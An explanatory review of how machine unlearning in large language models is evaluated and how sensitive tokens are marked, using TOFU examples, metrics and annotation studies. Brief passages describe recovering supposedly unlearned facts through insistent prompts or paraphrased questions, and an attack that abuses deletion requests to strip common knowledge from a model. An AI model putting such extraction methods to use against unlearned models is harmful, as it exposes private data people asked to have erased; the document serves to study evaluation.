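# Checking what sensitive content survives machine unlearning in large language models

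## What does it mean for content to survive unlearning?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen training material no longer influences its behavior. For large language models, that material is usually a person's private details, a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help someone do serious harm. Some of the reasons for unlearning are legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), cites both as reasons developers want unlearning methods.

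Checking whether unlearning worked is a separate problem from carrying it out, because a model can stop giving an answer for several reasons, only one of which is that the information is gone.

### How a model holds a fact

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large collection of numbers. During training, an algorithm runs the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts these numbers slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

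*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning with 200 made-up authors. One of them is Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer. A model trained on the sentence "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer" gives "civil" a high probability after "is a", and "engineer" a high probability after "civil". The model stores the sentence as many small changes to parameters that also serve other sentences, not as text. Researchers have tried to locate the parameters behind a given fact, with mixed success. Ren and colleagues report an experiment in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model unlearned a fact just as well as changing the supposedly relevant ones.

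Deleting a source file after training does not change the model, because the file is used only during training. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats deleting a record and removing its influence as different outcomes that need different evidence. It adds that a deployed system may also hold copies in search indexes, caches and stored conversations, which changing the model's parameters would not remove.

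The obvious remedy is to retrain the model without the offending material, and the field's three basic terms come from this idea. The forget set contains the texts or question-answer pairs whose content must be removed. The retain set is the material on which the model should behave as before. The retrained reference model is trained without the forget set and is the standard for successful unlearning. Given the question about Hsiao's father, it would still guess an answer, perhaps "a teacher", and would occasionally be right.

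Under Xu and colleagues' strict definition, unlearning is exact only if the updated parameters follow the same probability distribution as retrained ones, given the randomness of training. Agreement on a finite list of questions does not establish that. Retraining a large model is also so expensive that a retrained model for comparison rarely exists outside research. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* that if one did exist, the developer could simply release it instead of unlearning.

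### TOFU, a benchmark with a known answer

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) avoids this problem by reducing the compute that retraining takes. Maini and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a set of attributes for each invented author, such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations, and had it write 20 question-answer pairs about each one, 4,000 in all. They then fine-tuned existing models on the pairs, which means training them a little further on a small body of text. Because the authors are fictitious, the models cannot have learned the facts anywhere else.

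The task in TOFU is to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which is 2, 10 or 20 people and 40, 200 or 400 questions. For each split, the researchers make a reference model by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a shared software framework for such tests, counts TOFU among the three most cited and used benchmarks in the field.

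TOFU's forget set is complete by construction, but a model may have learned a real fact from documents nobody has identified. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can leave out records from which the model also learned the fact. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right data to forget is one of the two main challenges in practice, and that TOFU addresses only the other.

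### From a request to a check

Suppose Hsiao Yun-Hwa were real and asked a developer to remove her family's details. Someone would have to confirm that she is entitled to ask and establish what she wants removed. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sample-level requests, which name particular texts, from entity-level requests, which cover everything the model can produce about a person, a book or a topic. Developers usually handle an entity-level request by collecting or generating texts about the entity and using those as the forget set.

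The developer then chooses the targets, which includes deciding which words in those texts are sensitive. For example, "civil engineer" is sensitive, but "the father of" is not. The developer also needs a retain set, and a suitable one may be as hard to find as the forget set.

The developer then updates the model. To check the result, the evaluator asks the updated model the forget-set questions, compares its behaviour with the reference if there is one, and tests the retain set for damage. TOFU adds questions about real authors and general facts to see how far the damage spreads. Xu and colleagues continue the process beyond this check because the developer will keep updating the system, and a later update can bring the content back.

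### The main kinds of update

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set, where ordinary training would lower it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so it has no upper limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the updates do not weaken once the answer has become improbable, so the parameters keep changing until the model produces gibberish. A common variant, gradient difference, trains normally on the retain set at the same time.

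Preference-based methods adapt a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO), introduced by Zhang and colleagues, uses only the worse answer, which it takes from the forget set. Its loss for one answer is (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the answer's current probability, p₀ is its probability before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. As p falls far below p₀, the loss flattens out near zero and training lowers p less strongly, so the model drifts towards collapse much more slowly than under gradient ascent. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

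Representation methods work on the internal values a model computes between reading a text and predicting the next token. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which trains the model so that forget-set text produces values close to a fixed random direction, while retain-set text produces the same values as before. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a paper on hazardous knowledge, introduced RMU. An early version of the paper described a method that steered the values towards those of a novice in the subject.

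Prompt-based methods add to the model's input without changing its parameters. For instance, they may add an instruction to refuse questions on a topic, or a few worked examples in which the forget-set question has a wrong answer.

Ren and colleagues sort these methods by their intended effect. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove the knowledge, while RMU and the prompt-based methods are meant only to keep it out of the output. A method's actual effect may differ from its intended one, however, and Ren and colleagues also collect evidence that gradient ascent may in practice only suppress the knowledge.

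In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) put the question about Hsiao's father to models updated in different ways. One of the updates was their own method, also called Cascade, which combines changes to internal values with changes to output probabilities.

| Update | Kind | Profession given for the father |
|---|---|---|
| None | | civil engineer |
| SimNPO | preference-based | civil engineer |
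| Gradient difference | gradient ascent plus normal training on the retain set | an engineer |
| NPO | preference-based | bricklayer |
| RMU | representation | software engineer |
| Gradient ascent | gradient ascent | none (repeated question marks and similar tokens) |
| Cascade | combined | none (a refusal) |

The table shows how many different things can happen to a fact after unlearning, and only SimNPO's answer is easy to classify. One question is not enough to rank the methods, though. SimNPO fails outright here, yet it came first when Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on ten measures. Results also depend heavily on settings.

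### Four ways to survive

Content survives most plainly when the model repeats it word for word. After unlearning with SimNPO, the model still returned the training sentence about the father exactly. Verbatim survival matters most for copyright, where the owner wants the wording itself removed.

A fact can also survive as a paraphrase. "He designs roads and bridges for a living" shares almost no wording with the training sentence but still reveals the father's profession. The answer "an engineer", from gradient difference, keeps the field but drops the specialty. Whether that counts as leakage, meaning the appearance of forgotten content in a model's output, depends on how much the unlearning request was meant to cover.

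Readers can also infer some content from related facts. Another TOFU question asks for a work of Hsiao's that her life influenced, and the answer is a book on engineering leadership inspired by her father's work as a civil engineer. If a model gave only the title and mentioned that her father's job had inspired the book, most readers would come close to guessing his profession, even though the model hadn't mentioned civil engineering. At least three of her 20 pairs state the father's profession or hint at it in this way. Removing one leaves the others, which is part of why Qiu and colleagues consider forgetting an entity much harder than forgetting a text.

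Inference also causes false alarms. Miao and colleagues show a multiple-choice question about how the father of an author called Yun influenced her leadership books. The correct answer is that he provides practical examples of leadership, and one of the wrong answers is that he discourages her from writing. A model with no training on Yun could pick the correct answer.

Finally, content that never appears in ordinary answers may still be recoverable by rewording the question, prompting more insistently or training the model a little further. Dorna and colleagues note that language models often fail to produce facts that their parameters still encode. They cite work in which just paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

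### Why a refusal or gibberish settles nothing

Cascade's reply to the question about the father was "I'm not sure I can help with that." This reply is equally compatible with the fact having been completely removed and with the fact being intact in a model trained to decline. Maini and colleagues raise this worry, asking how one could know that the information is gone if a model always abstains when someone asks about a person.

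Yu and colleagues report a case where the answer was still in the model after unlearning. They asked several models to name another invented author, Tae-ho Park, first directly and then with a prompt that pressed for the memorized answer. When asked directly, Cascade's model refused and RMU's replied that the details were unavailable. Both produced the name with the stronger prompt. Yu and colleagues call this a rare case for their own method, and one example cannot show how common it is. The model that had undergone no unlearning garbled the name when asked directly and got it right with the stronger prompt, so a failure to answer does not show that anyone has tried to remove the answer.

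Refusing to answer also falls short of the standard. Nothing in the retrained reference's training would lead it to single out Hsiao Yun-Hwa, so a model that answers questions about other authors but refuses those about her behaves differently from the reference. That difference hints that there was information about her to hide.

Gibberish is worse evidence of forgetting. Maini and colleagues print a reply about another fictitious author's career that begins sensibly and then repeats the word "running". A model in this state cannot express the forgotten fact, but it may be unable to express much else either. A row of question marks shows that the model is damaged, but nobody can tell from it whether the parameters still favour "civil engineer" over "dentist".

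Even a fluent wrong answer such as "bricklayer", which is the hoped-for result, leaves some doubt about whether the model has forgotten the right one. Software that always picks the most probable next token shows only that token. Maini and colleagues point out that a model may start to answer wrongly while the right answer keeps its earlier probability, which they call an illusion of forgetting.

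### Three measures

Researchers therefore lean on numbers, and three of them turn up constantly.

ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, with gaps allowed. TOFU uses the recall form, which divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference answer. The reference answer "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer" has nine words. RMU's wrong answer, which only replaces "civil" with "software", shares eight of them and scores 0.89. The correct answer "He is a civil engineer" shares four and scores 0.44. If a lower score means better forgetting, a model that leaks the fact ranks above one that does not. Miao and colleagues show the same reversal with a question about who wrote the Harry Potter books.

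This also means that an unlearned model should score about the same on ROUGE-L as a model that never saw the data, not zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before it had seen any of TOFU's fictional authors, and 0.98 after fine-tuning. In several of the comparisons by Yu and colleagues, retrained reference models score between 0.37 and 0.43 on answers they never saw, by using the expected phrasing and guessing. In one of these comparisons, gradient ascent scores 0.00 on both ROUGE-L and general usefulness. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports the same pattern on the 5% and 10% splits, where older methods fell far below the reference because their answers were mostly nonsense. ROUGE-L is only moderately good at detecting knowledge. When Dorna and colleagues built 30 models with the target facts and 30 without, it separated the two groups with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is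 chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Membership inference tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to the text rather than from its answers to questions. Models tend to assign unusually high probability to text they were trained on. If the sentence about Hsiao's father still stands out in this way from comparable sentences that were never in training, a trace remains, whatever the model outputs when asked. PrivLeak, a common summary measure, takes the test's success rate on the unlearned model (the AUC, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1 for a test that works), subtracts its rate on the retrained reference, and divides the difference by the reference rate. Zero is ideal. A large positive or negative value means that the forgotten texts can still be distinguished from texts that were never in training, whether because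 the model assigns them unusually high probability or abnormally low probability.

Forget quality is TOFU's measure of how closely an unlearned model resembles the retrained reference on the forget set. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio: the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, adjusted for length. A model that still favours "civil engineer" has a ratio near zero on that question. They compare the two models' ratios across the whole forget set with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the forget quality. A high value means that the test finds no significant difference between the models. A model trained on all the authors had a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split.

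None of the original baselines reached the usual threshold of 0.05 on the 1% split. In tests by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, 2026), several methods scored above 0.91, but adversarial prompts still recovered much of the content from the same models.

Part of the explanation is statistical. A high p-value means that the test found no significant difference, which happens easily with small samples. With 40 questions, a change in one answer can move the gap between the two distributions by at most 1/40, or 0.025. The gap must reach about 0.3 for the models to count as different at the 5% level, so roughly a dozen answers would have to shift together. A model could still state, word for word, that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer and get an excellent forget quality score.

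## Which words count as sensitive, and who marks them?

ROUGE-L and forget quality score whole answers, including the ordinary words around a fact. To check whether a model leaked the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, an evaluator first has to decide which words state it. An annotator (a person, a program or a language model) marks each run of such words as a sensitive span, and the evaluator then looks only at those spans.

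Developers use the same kind of marks while unlearning. Most methods train the model to forget every token in the forget set, including words like "that" and "she", as Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*. In *Selective Forgetting*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe how someone could exploit this by mixing common knowledge into their personal data and then asking for that data to be deleted. They simulated the attack with a sentence about Donald Trump being the 45th US president. A model could no longer finish the sentence after unlearning whole texts, but it still could after unlearning only selected spans.

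### What "sensitive" means

Wang and colleagues count text as sensitive if it risks a privacy leak, as an email address does, and their method, SEUL, targets this text. They note that a developer could instead target toxic words or something else. Under their definition, an email address is sensitive in any document.

In *Decouple to Forget*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) count a detail as sensitive only if the answer adds it to what the question already says, because a user who has typed a name learns nothing from reading it back. For example, one TOFU question gives an author's birthplace, birth date and genre and asks for her name, so "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" is sensitive and the birth details are not. When a question names her and asks about her father's profession, only "civil engineer" is sensitive.

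In their instructions to a language model, Cong and colleagues distinguish "unlearn-sensitive" facts from "privacy-sensitive" ones. An unlearn-sensitive fact is the smallest piece of the answer that satisfies the question, while a privacy-sensitive fact identifies a person. The title of one of Hsiao's books is unlearn-sensitive if someone asks for it, even though book titles are public. A birth date in an answer about someone's job is privacy-sensitive, but the model should leave it unmarked because nobody asked for it. The paper's instructions for human annotators are broader and cover any sensitive attribute that the answer introduces, including dates, so a volunteer would mark the birth date.

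The question-based definition also misses answers that confirm a sensitive fact already in the question. If someone asks "Is Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father a civil engineer?" and the model replies "Yes", it confirms his profession without adding any word that the definition covers. Cong and colleagues do not always follow the definition. In one of their worked examples, the question states that Hsiao belongs to the LGBTQ+ community and asks how this has influenced her work, but their edited answer still removes the reference to her identity.

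In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) divide the words of each answer into unwanted words, which carry private or copyrighted content, and general words, such as "the" and stock phrases. They also object that SEUL handles only continuous runs of text, although the words that carry a fact may be scattered across a sentence.

*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) separates forget-specific tokens from structural ones. A structural token is one that the model would produce even if it had never seen the forget set, such as "is" after "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa". The distinction depends on the model's training rather than on anyone's privacy. If a text in the retain set also gave the father's profession, "civil engineer" would no longer be forget-specific, even if the family wanted it removed.

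The definitions differ on whether Hsiao's own name counts as sensitive in the sentence about her father. A privacy definition would normally cover it because it is personal information. Cong and colleagues exclude it because the question contains it, and Zhou and colleagues exclude an author's name unless the question asks for it. Yüce and colleagues list names among their examples of forget-specific tokens, but a model can copy Hsiao's from the question without having learned anything about her.

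None of these definitions specifies how much detail must be removed. Cong and colleagues replace "civil engineer" with a phrase about working in a technical field and count that as safe. Someone who wanted the father's work kept entirely private might disagree. They are stricter about gender identity and forbid even loosely related descriptions, because readers could infer the identity from them.

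Some material has no sensitive words to mark. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that hazardous knowledge is often spread over a whole passage rather than contained in particular tokens. Copyright poses a different problem because an owner who objects to verbatim copying cares about the sequence of words, including "the" and "of".

### Human annotators and name-finding software

Wang and colleagues had two people mark the sensitive words in 50 texts from their forget set, which consists of 200-token excerpts from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They then used these human marks as the standard for judging automatic ones.

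Cong and colleagues describe a more formal procedure with two volunteers, a computer science postgraduate and a senior researcher experienced in language processing and data governance. The volunteers began with a pilot to agree on how to read the policy and handle aliases, partial mentions and paraphrases. Both then marked a shared subset of the answers, Cong and colleagues measured how often their spans overlapped, and the senior researcher settled the disagreements. The procedure produced 1,739 spans in 400 TOFU answers, a little over four per answer, and 1,648 in 400 answers from KnowUnDo, a benchmark of invented private information.

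People may not have produced all of these marks. Elsewhere in the paper, Cong and colleagues attribute the same 1,739 TOFU spans to a preprocessing pipeline that relies on a language model. Anyone who uses the spans to test how well a language model marks text might therefore be comparing one model's marks with another's.

Marking words by hand is slow, and the work grows with every document. Two volunteers can mark 400 short answers, but a single book in a copyright case may have over 100,000 words.

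Named-entity recognition is much cheaper. This software finds the names of people, places and organizations in a text, and often dates and amounts. Wang and colleagues ran such a toolkit on their 50 texts and treated everything it found as sensitive. The software doesn't distinguish private information from public information, so it marks a company's name in a software license as readily as a patient's name. It also misses sensitive facts that are not names. Most such tools would pass over "civil engineer", for example, because it is an ordinary description.

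Another shortcut is to run a parser and mark every noun, as one method in Yüce and colleagues' comparison does. This would catch "engineer", but it would also mark "father" and miss the adjective "civil".

### Marking improbable words

SEUL's fast method uses the model itself. Wang and colleagues assume that private details are rare in the training data, so that the model finds them hard to predict. The procedure has three steps:

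1. The software runs the original model over the text and records the log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it.
2. It selects every token whose log-probability is below a threshold α. The threshold is either a fixed number or the average for that text.
3. It fills small gaps. If two selected tokens have a single unselected token between them, it selects that one too, and it then joins neighboring tokens into spans.

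The third step is there because the middle of a name or phrase is often easy to predict from its beginning. The procedure takes one pass of the model over the text, and Wang and colleagues note that a developer could do it during training.

Marking the tokens whose probability falls below the text's average assumes that sensitive details look rare to the model. This assumption is weak for memorized details, where unlearning matters most, because the model gives them a high probability. The method also marks at least one token in any text, even one with nothing private in it, unless all the tokens are equally probable.

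Zhou and colleagues measure predictability with a different model, DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. Their software replaces each word of the answer in turn with a blank and gives DistilBERT the question and the rest of the answer. It labels the word general if DistilBERT predicts it correctly and unwanted if not.

DistilBERT was not trained on the forget set, so memorization by the larger model does not distort the test. But the software blanks out only one word at a time, and the rest of a phrase can make the missing word easy to guess. Given "civil", DistilBERT might well guess "engineer", and the software would then mark "civil" but not "engineer".

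Zhou and colleagues used DistilBERT to process MUSE, a benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, because the text was too long for the larger GPT models. Each sample from the books has about 175,000 words, or more than 200,000 tokens, and the models available to them accepted at most 128,000 tokens. Processing MUSE took a few hours on a server with Nvidia H100 chips.

### Asking a language model

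SEUL's slower method has two stages. In the first, Wang and colleagues give a model such as ChatGPT a few marked examples and prompt it to list the sensitive spans in a new text. Software then matches each span against the original text to remove any wording the model made up. In the second stage, a language model scores each span's sensitivity as 0, 1 or 2 without access to the text it came from, and software drops the spans that score 0.

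Hiding the text makes the second judgment more independent, since the model cannot repeat its earlier reasoning. This works well for an email address, which is recognizable on its own. "Civil engineer" is harder to judge because it is a personal detail in a sentence about a named woman's father, but without that context it is just an occupation and could easily score 0.

Wang and colleagues used these marks to calculate two leakage scores that count only sensitive words. Their main unlearning runs relied instead on the less resource-intensive probability threshold. Because training and testing selected sensitive words in different ways, a method could not do well merely by forgetting the words its own threshold had selected.

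For TOFU, Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the target words in each answer, following a page of written rules. Target words are those that answer the question directly and are enough for a complete answer, such as places, occupations and technical terms. An author's name counts only if the question asks for it. Words that only give context do not count, such as "father" when the question asks about a parent's occupation. The job took several minutes.

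Cong and colleagues use a language model to state the purpose of the question, break the answer into separate facts, and give each fact the two labels described above. They also define the smallest set of facts that must be removed. A checker must find no leak in the answer without those facts, but must find one if any single fact is put back.

This definition works for a fact that the answer states twice, because both statements must be removed. It is ambiguous for facts that reveal something only in combination. Suppose a birthplace and a birth year together identify a woman, but neither does alone. Removing either one is enough, and the definition does not determine which one to remove. The checker's errors also carry over into the marks.

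The full method calls an outside model twice for each forget-set item, once to extract the facts and once to write a replacement answer that leaves out the sensitive ones.

### Comparing predictions with and without the information

A more direct approach is to look for the words that only the forget set could have taught. Wan and colleagues train two assistant models, one on all the data and one on the retain set alone. Their software compares the probabilities that the two models give to each token in the forget set, and selects the token if they differ by more than a threshold γ, which the researchers tune.

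Suppose that after "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a", the assistant trained on everything gives "civil" a probability of 0.90 and the other assistant gives it 0.03. The difference is 0.87, so with a threshold of 0.5 the software selects the word. For "is", the two probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.97, and the software does not select it because the difference is only 0.01.

Wan and colleagues then extend the selection to the two tokens on either side, to include the rest of a phrase. This adds "engineer", but also "is a". However, their published pseudocode, followed literally, removes the two later tokens from the selection again unless they pass the threshold themselves.

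This approach comes closest to the meaning of unlearning, but it is awkward in practice because a full-sized assistant trained on only the retain set is already a retrained reference model. One version, by Wan and colleagues, uses assistants based on Mistral-7B, which has seven billion parameters.

Their other version uses n-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the previous few words in the training text. Each takes up only about 20 megabytes. For TOFU, the models use just the previous two words. They predict "civil" from "is a" alone, with no information about Hsiao, so the difference between the assistants reflects how often "civil" follows "is a" in each collection. Wan and colleagues still report slightly better overall results with the n-gram assistants.

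Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, avoid assistant models by blanking out all the nouns in the question and measuring how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. A large change suggests that the token depends on what the question is about.

To catch facts that the model has learned only weakly, they combine this with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They scale both measures to run from 0 to 1. By default, they then score each token as 0.7 × change + 0.3 × entropy and keep the top 20% in each sample.

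The method requires one more pass of the model per sample, plus software to find the nouns. Wu and Zhou note that their scores may be less precise where a text expresses a fact through pronouns or indirect references. Another limitation is that the method marks a fifth of the tokens in every answer, whether it is a long answer with one private word or one made up almost entirely of private details.

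### What the model can forget without harm

Yüce and colleagues start from the retain set. They call a token forget-specific if a model could forget it and still do as well as possible on everything it is supposed to keep. For one token i, they define the retain conflict as

κᵢ = min over θ of [R(θ) − R* + ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓ_min]

Here θ are the model's parameters, R(θ) is the model's loss on the retain set, and R* is the lowest loss any parameters could achieve on that set. The forget loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how far the model is from having forgotten the token, and ℓ_min is its lowest possible value. The formula finds the parameters that minimize the sum of the damage to performance on the retain set and the forgetting still to be done.

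If some set of parameters forgets "civil" completely and raises the retain loss by only 0.01, the conflict for "civil" is at most 0.01. A model that cannot produce "is" after "The father of" will probably do badly on questions about other authors' fathers, so "is" should have a larger conflict. The definition requires a forget loss with a minimum. The loss in plain gradient ascent has no minimum, so Yüce and colleagues use a modified loss that levels off.

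They prove that the idea works under the main assumption that forgetting all the forget-specific tokens together adds little to the loss, while forgetting any single structural token adds clearly more. Suppose a developer fixes the share of tokens to select, then looks for the selection and parameters that together minimize the total loss. If that share is no larger than the true share of forget-specific tokens, the best solution selects no structural tokens. If the two shares are equal, it selects all the forget-specific tokens.

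Calculating the conflict directly would take a full round of training for every token, so ATWU learns a score for each token instead. It multiplies the model's internal values at that token by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Every token starts at 0.5. Training alternates between updating the model with the current scores and updating the scores with the model held fixed. Extra terms in the loss push each score towards 0 or 1 and keep the average near the chosen share.

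This requires no outside annotator and little extra computation, but the developer has to guess the share. Yüce and colleagues acknowledge that very small forget sets may provide too little signal and that the split between the two kinds of token may be only approximate.

The formula also has a deeper problem, because a large enough model could learn to avoid "is" only in sentences about Hsiao. The retain set has no such sentences, so this would do no measurable harm, and "is" would have a conflict near zero as well. ATWU partly avoids this problem because of its simple scorer, not because of the definition. The scorer uses one set of weights for every token, which favors general patterns over exceptions for one author.

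### Four rules applied to one answer

The following comparison is an illustration, not an experiment. It uses the question "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" and the answer "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer." For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

To illustrate SEUL's probability threshold, suppose the model has barely learned the answer and gives its nine words these probabilities, in order: 0.3, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.8. The average log-probability is about −1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37, and three words fall below it.

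| Rule | Words it would probably mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity recognition | Hsiao Yun-Hwa | the only name in the sentence |
| SEUL's probability threshold | The father; civil | the only words with a probability below 0.37 |
| Zhou and colleagues' written rules | civil engineer | the words that answer the question |
| Wu and Zhou's masking | father; Hsiao | the words that are hardest to predict once the question has lost its nouns |

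Only the written rules mark the whole profession and nothing else. Cong and colleagues use this question as a worked example and also mark "civil engineer". Named-entity recognition marks the one detail that the user already typed.

The threshold marks "civil" but not "engineer", which is easy to predict after "civil". It works even less well when the model has memorized the answer. For example, if the model gives "The" a probability of 0.8 and every other word 0.98, the threshold marks only "The".

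Wu and Zhou's method works poorly on this sentence because the answer repeats the question. Hiding the question's nouns makes "father" and "Hsiao" hard to predict. But both words come before "civil" in the answer, so the model can still use them to predict the profession. The method would do much better on an answer that gave only the profession.

Yüce and colleagues compared several methods on a TOFU answer about the professions of an author's parents. SEUL's threshold, both versions of the assistant-model method and the noun rule all marked large parts of the sentence, including words unrelated to the professions. A method based on entropy alone gave weight to "respectable", "both" and "had", while ATWU gave most weight to the professions. However, ATWU's developers chose this single example. Methods do well on it by matching reference labels that Zhou and colleagues generated with a language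 model, and those labels reflect only one definition of "sensitive".

### Who gets to read the sensitive text?

Using an outside language model to mark sensitive words means sending people's details to another company. Someone who asks for their details to be erased probably does not expect this, and Yüce and colleagues argue that it contradicts the main purpose of unlearning. The problem rarely arises in research papers, because the authors described in TOFU are fictional. Wang and colleagues, however, used texts that contain real information. They hid an email address when they printed one example, but their two-stage method gives the language model the unedited text.

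Probability thresholds, DistilBERT, masking and ATWU can all run on the developer's own machines. An open-weight language model can too, although a smaller one may follow complicated rules less well. Human annotators need no outside service, but they have to read all the text.

The extraction step that Cong and colleagues use makes the exposure worse. They ask the outside model to list every fact in each answer and label the ones that identify a person. For a real deletion request, this would produce an organized file of the information the person wanted erased, and the developer would have to keep some version of it to check for leaks later.

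## How reliable are the labels?

Annotators often mark different words in the same sentence. To estimate how often an annotator is right, researchers compare its marks with a reference, usually made by people, and score how well the two match.

### Coverage, precision and kappa

In the sentence "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer", suppose the reference is "civil engineer" and SEUL's probability threshold marks "The", "father" and "civil". Coverage is the share of the reference words that the annotator marked, here one of two, or 50%. Precision is the share of the marked words that belong to the reference, here one of three, or 33%. The two numbers need to be read together, because an annotator can always reach full coverage by marking every word and can often reach full precision by marking only the most obvious one.

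Both also depend on the unit we count. If we count spans instead of words, the reference contains one span, and the threshold found half of it. Coverage is then 100% if any overlap counts and 0% if the whole span has to match.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck. Two annotators who mark only a few words each will agree about most of a text simply because both leave it alone. If two people each mark 6 tokens in a 200-token text and have none in common, they still agree on 188 tokens, or 94%. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

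κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often we would expect the two people to agree if both marked tokens at random. Here it is 0.03 × 0.03 (both mark the token) plus 0.97 × 0.97 (neither does), or about 0.942. Kappa is therefore about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. If the two people had four of their six marked tokens in common, they would agree on 98% of the text and kappa would be 0.66. In the nine-word sentence, the threshold and the reference agree on six words, but kappa is only 0.18.

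### Fifty texts and two human annotators

Wang and colleagues compared three automatic annotators' marks in 50 texts with those of two people. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last two are rough estimates from those figures. They assume that an annotator marked all of each span it found and that these spans were of average length.

| Annotator | Spans per text | Share of text marked | Coverage of human spans | Estimated precision | Estimated kappa |
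|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1.8 | 3.1% | | | |
| Named-entity recognition | 19.2 | 8.9% | 5.3% | 2% | −0.02 |
| Probability threshold | 8.6 | 13.7% | 72.0% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Language model | 4.5 | 9.5% | 75.1% | 25% | 0.34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the language model matches people best, but its lead in coverage is small. The two people marked about 90 spans in total. The language model found about 68 of them and the threshold found about 65. Checking another 50 texts could easily put the threshold ahead.

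The coverage figures also don't measure how much the automatic methods over-mark. The language model marked three times as much text as the people did, so at most a third of its marks could match theirs, even if it found everything they marked. For the threshold, less than a quarter could match. Some of the extra marks may be correct, since people overlook things too, but Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a stricter human standard.

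Named-entity recognition did worse than random marking. The software marked 8.9% of the text and covered 5.3% of what the people marked, while marking the same amount at random would cover about 8.9%. The software's figures are also hard to reconcile, because 8.9% of a 200-token text is about 18 tokens, too few for 19.2 separate spans. Wang and colleagues do not state whether they measured the 8.9% in tokens, words or characters.

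They also do not report precision or explain whether a partly marked span counts as covered. More importantly, they do not report how well the two people agreed, and it is unclear whether both marked every text. This makes the 75.1% hard to interpret. If each person found 95% of the other's spans, the language model is clearly worse than a person, but if each found only 75%, the model covers about as much as a second person would.

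### An agreement figure that nobody published

Cong and colleagues measured how often their two volunteers' spans overlapped, but they published neither the result nor the number of answers that both volunteers marked.

The figure would have overstated agreement anyway, because any overlap counted as a match. If one volunteer had marked "civil engineer" and the other the whole sentence, that would have counted as full agreement. One of the two volunteers also apparently settled the disagreements, so some final labels may reflect one person's opinion.

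The final labels contain more than four spans per answer, while the people in Wang and colleagues' test marked fewer than two in a 200-token text. Both the texts and the instructions differed. Cong and colleagues asked for every sensitive detail that the answer added to the question, and answers about invented authors consist mostly of such details.

Cong and colleagues do report one agreement figure, for the TOFU spans. When they repeated the extraction with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, it reproduced 1,628 of the 1,739 spans exactly, or 93.6%. The paper leaves unclear whether people or a language model produced the original spans, and the meaning of the figure depends on which it was. If the volunteers marked them, a cheap language model can closely match people on short answers. If a language model did, probably GPT-4o, the test shows only that two models from the same company agree, and they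 may well make the same mistakes. The figure also covers only the original spans, and they do not report how many extra spans GPT-4.1-mini marked.

### Scoring tokens against GPT-4o's labels

Some methods give each token a score instead of a yes-or-no mark. Yüce and colleagues rate these scores by AUROC, a measure also used in membership inference. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sensitive token scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one from the same answer. On their scale, 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

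The sentence about Hsiao's father has two sensitive words and seven ordinary ones, which makes 14 pairs. If "civil" outscores all seven ordinary words and "engineer" outscores four of them, the method ranks 11 of the 14 pairs correctly and scores 79.

On TOFU, the scores that ATWU learns during unlearning averaged 75. Marking all nouns, scoring by entropy and using a weighting called "importance" each reached 67 to 68. SEUL's threshold and both versions of Wan and colleagues' assistant-model method fell between 54 and 63. A method that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently got 33, well below chance. Reversing its ranking would have produced 67, which suggests that sensitive words in TOFU tend to be less probable than the words around them.

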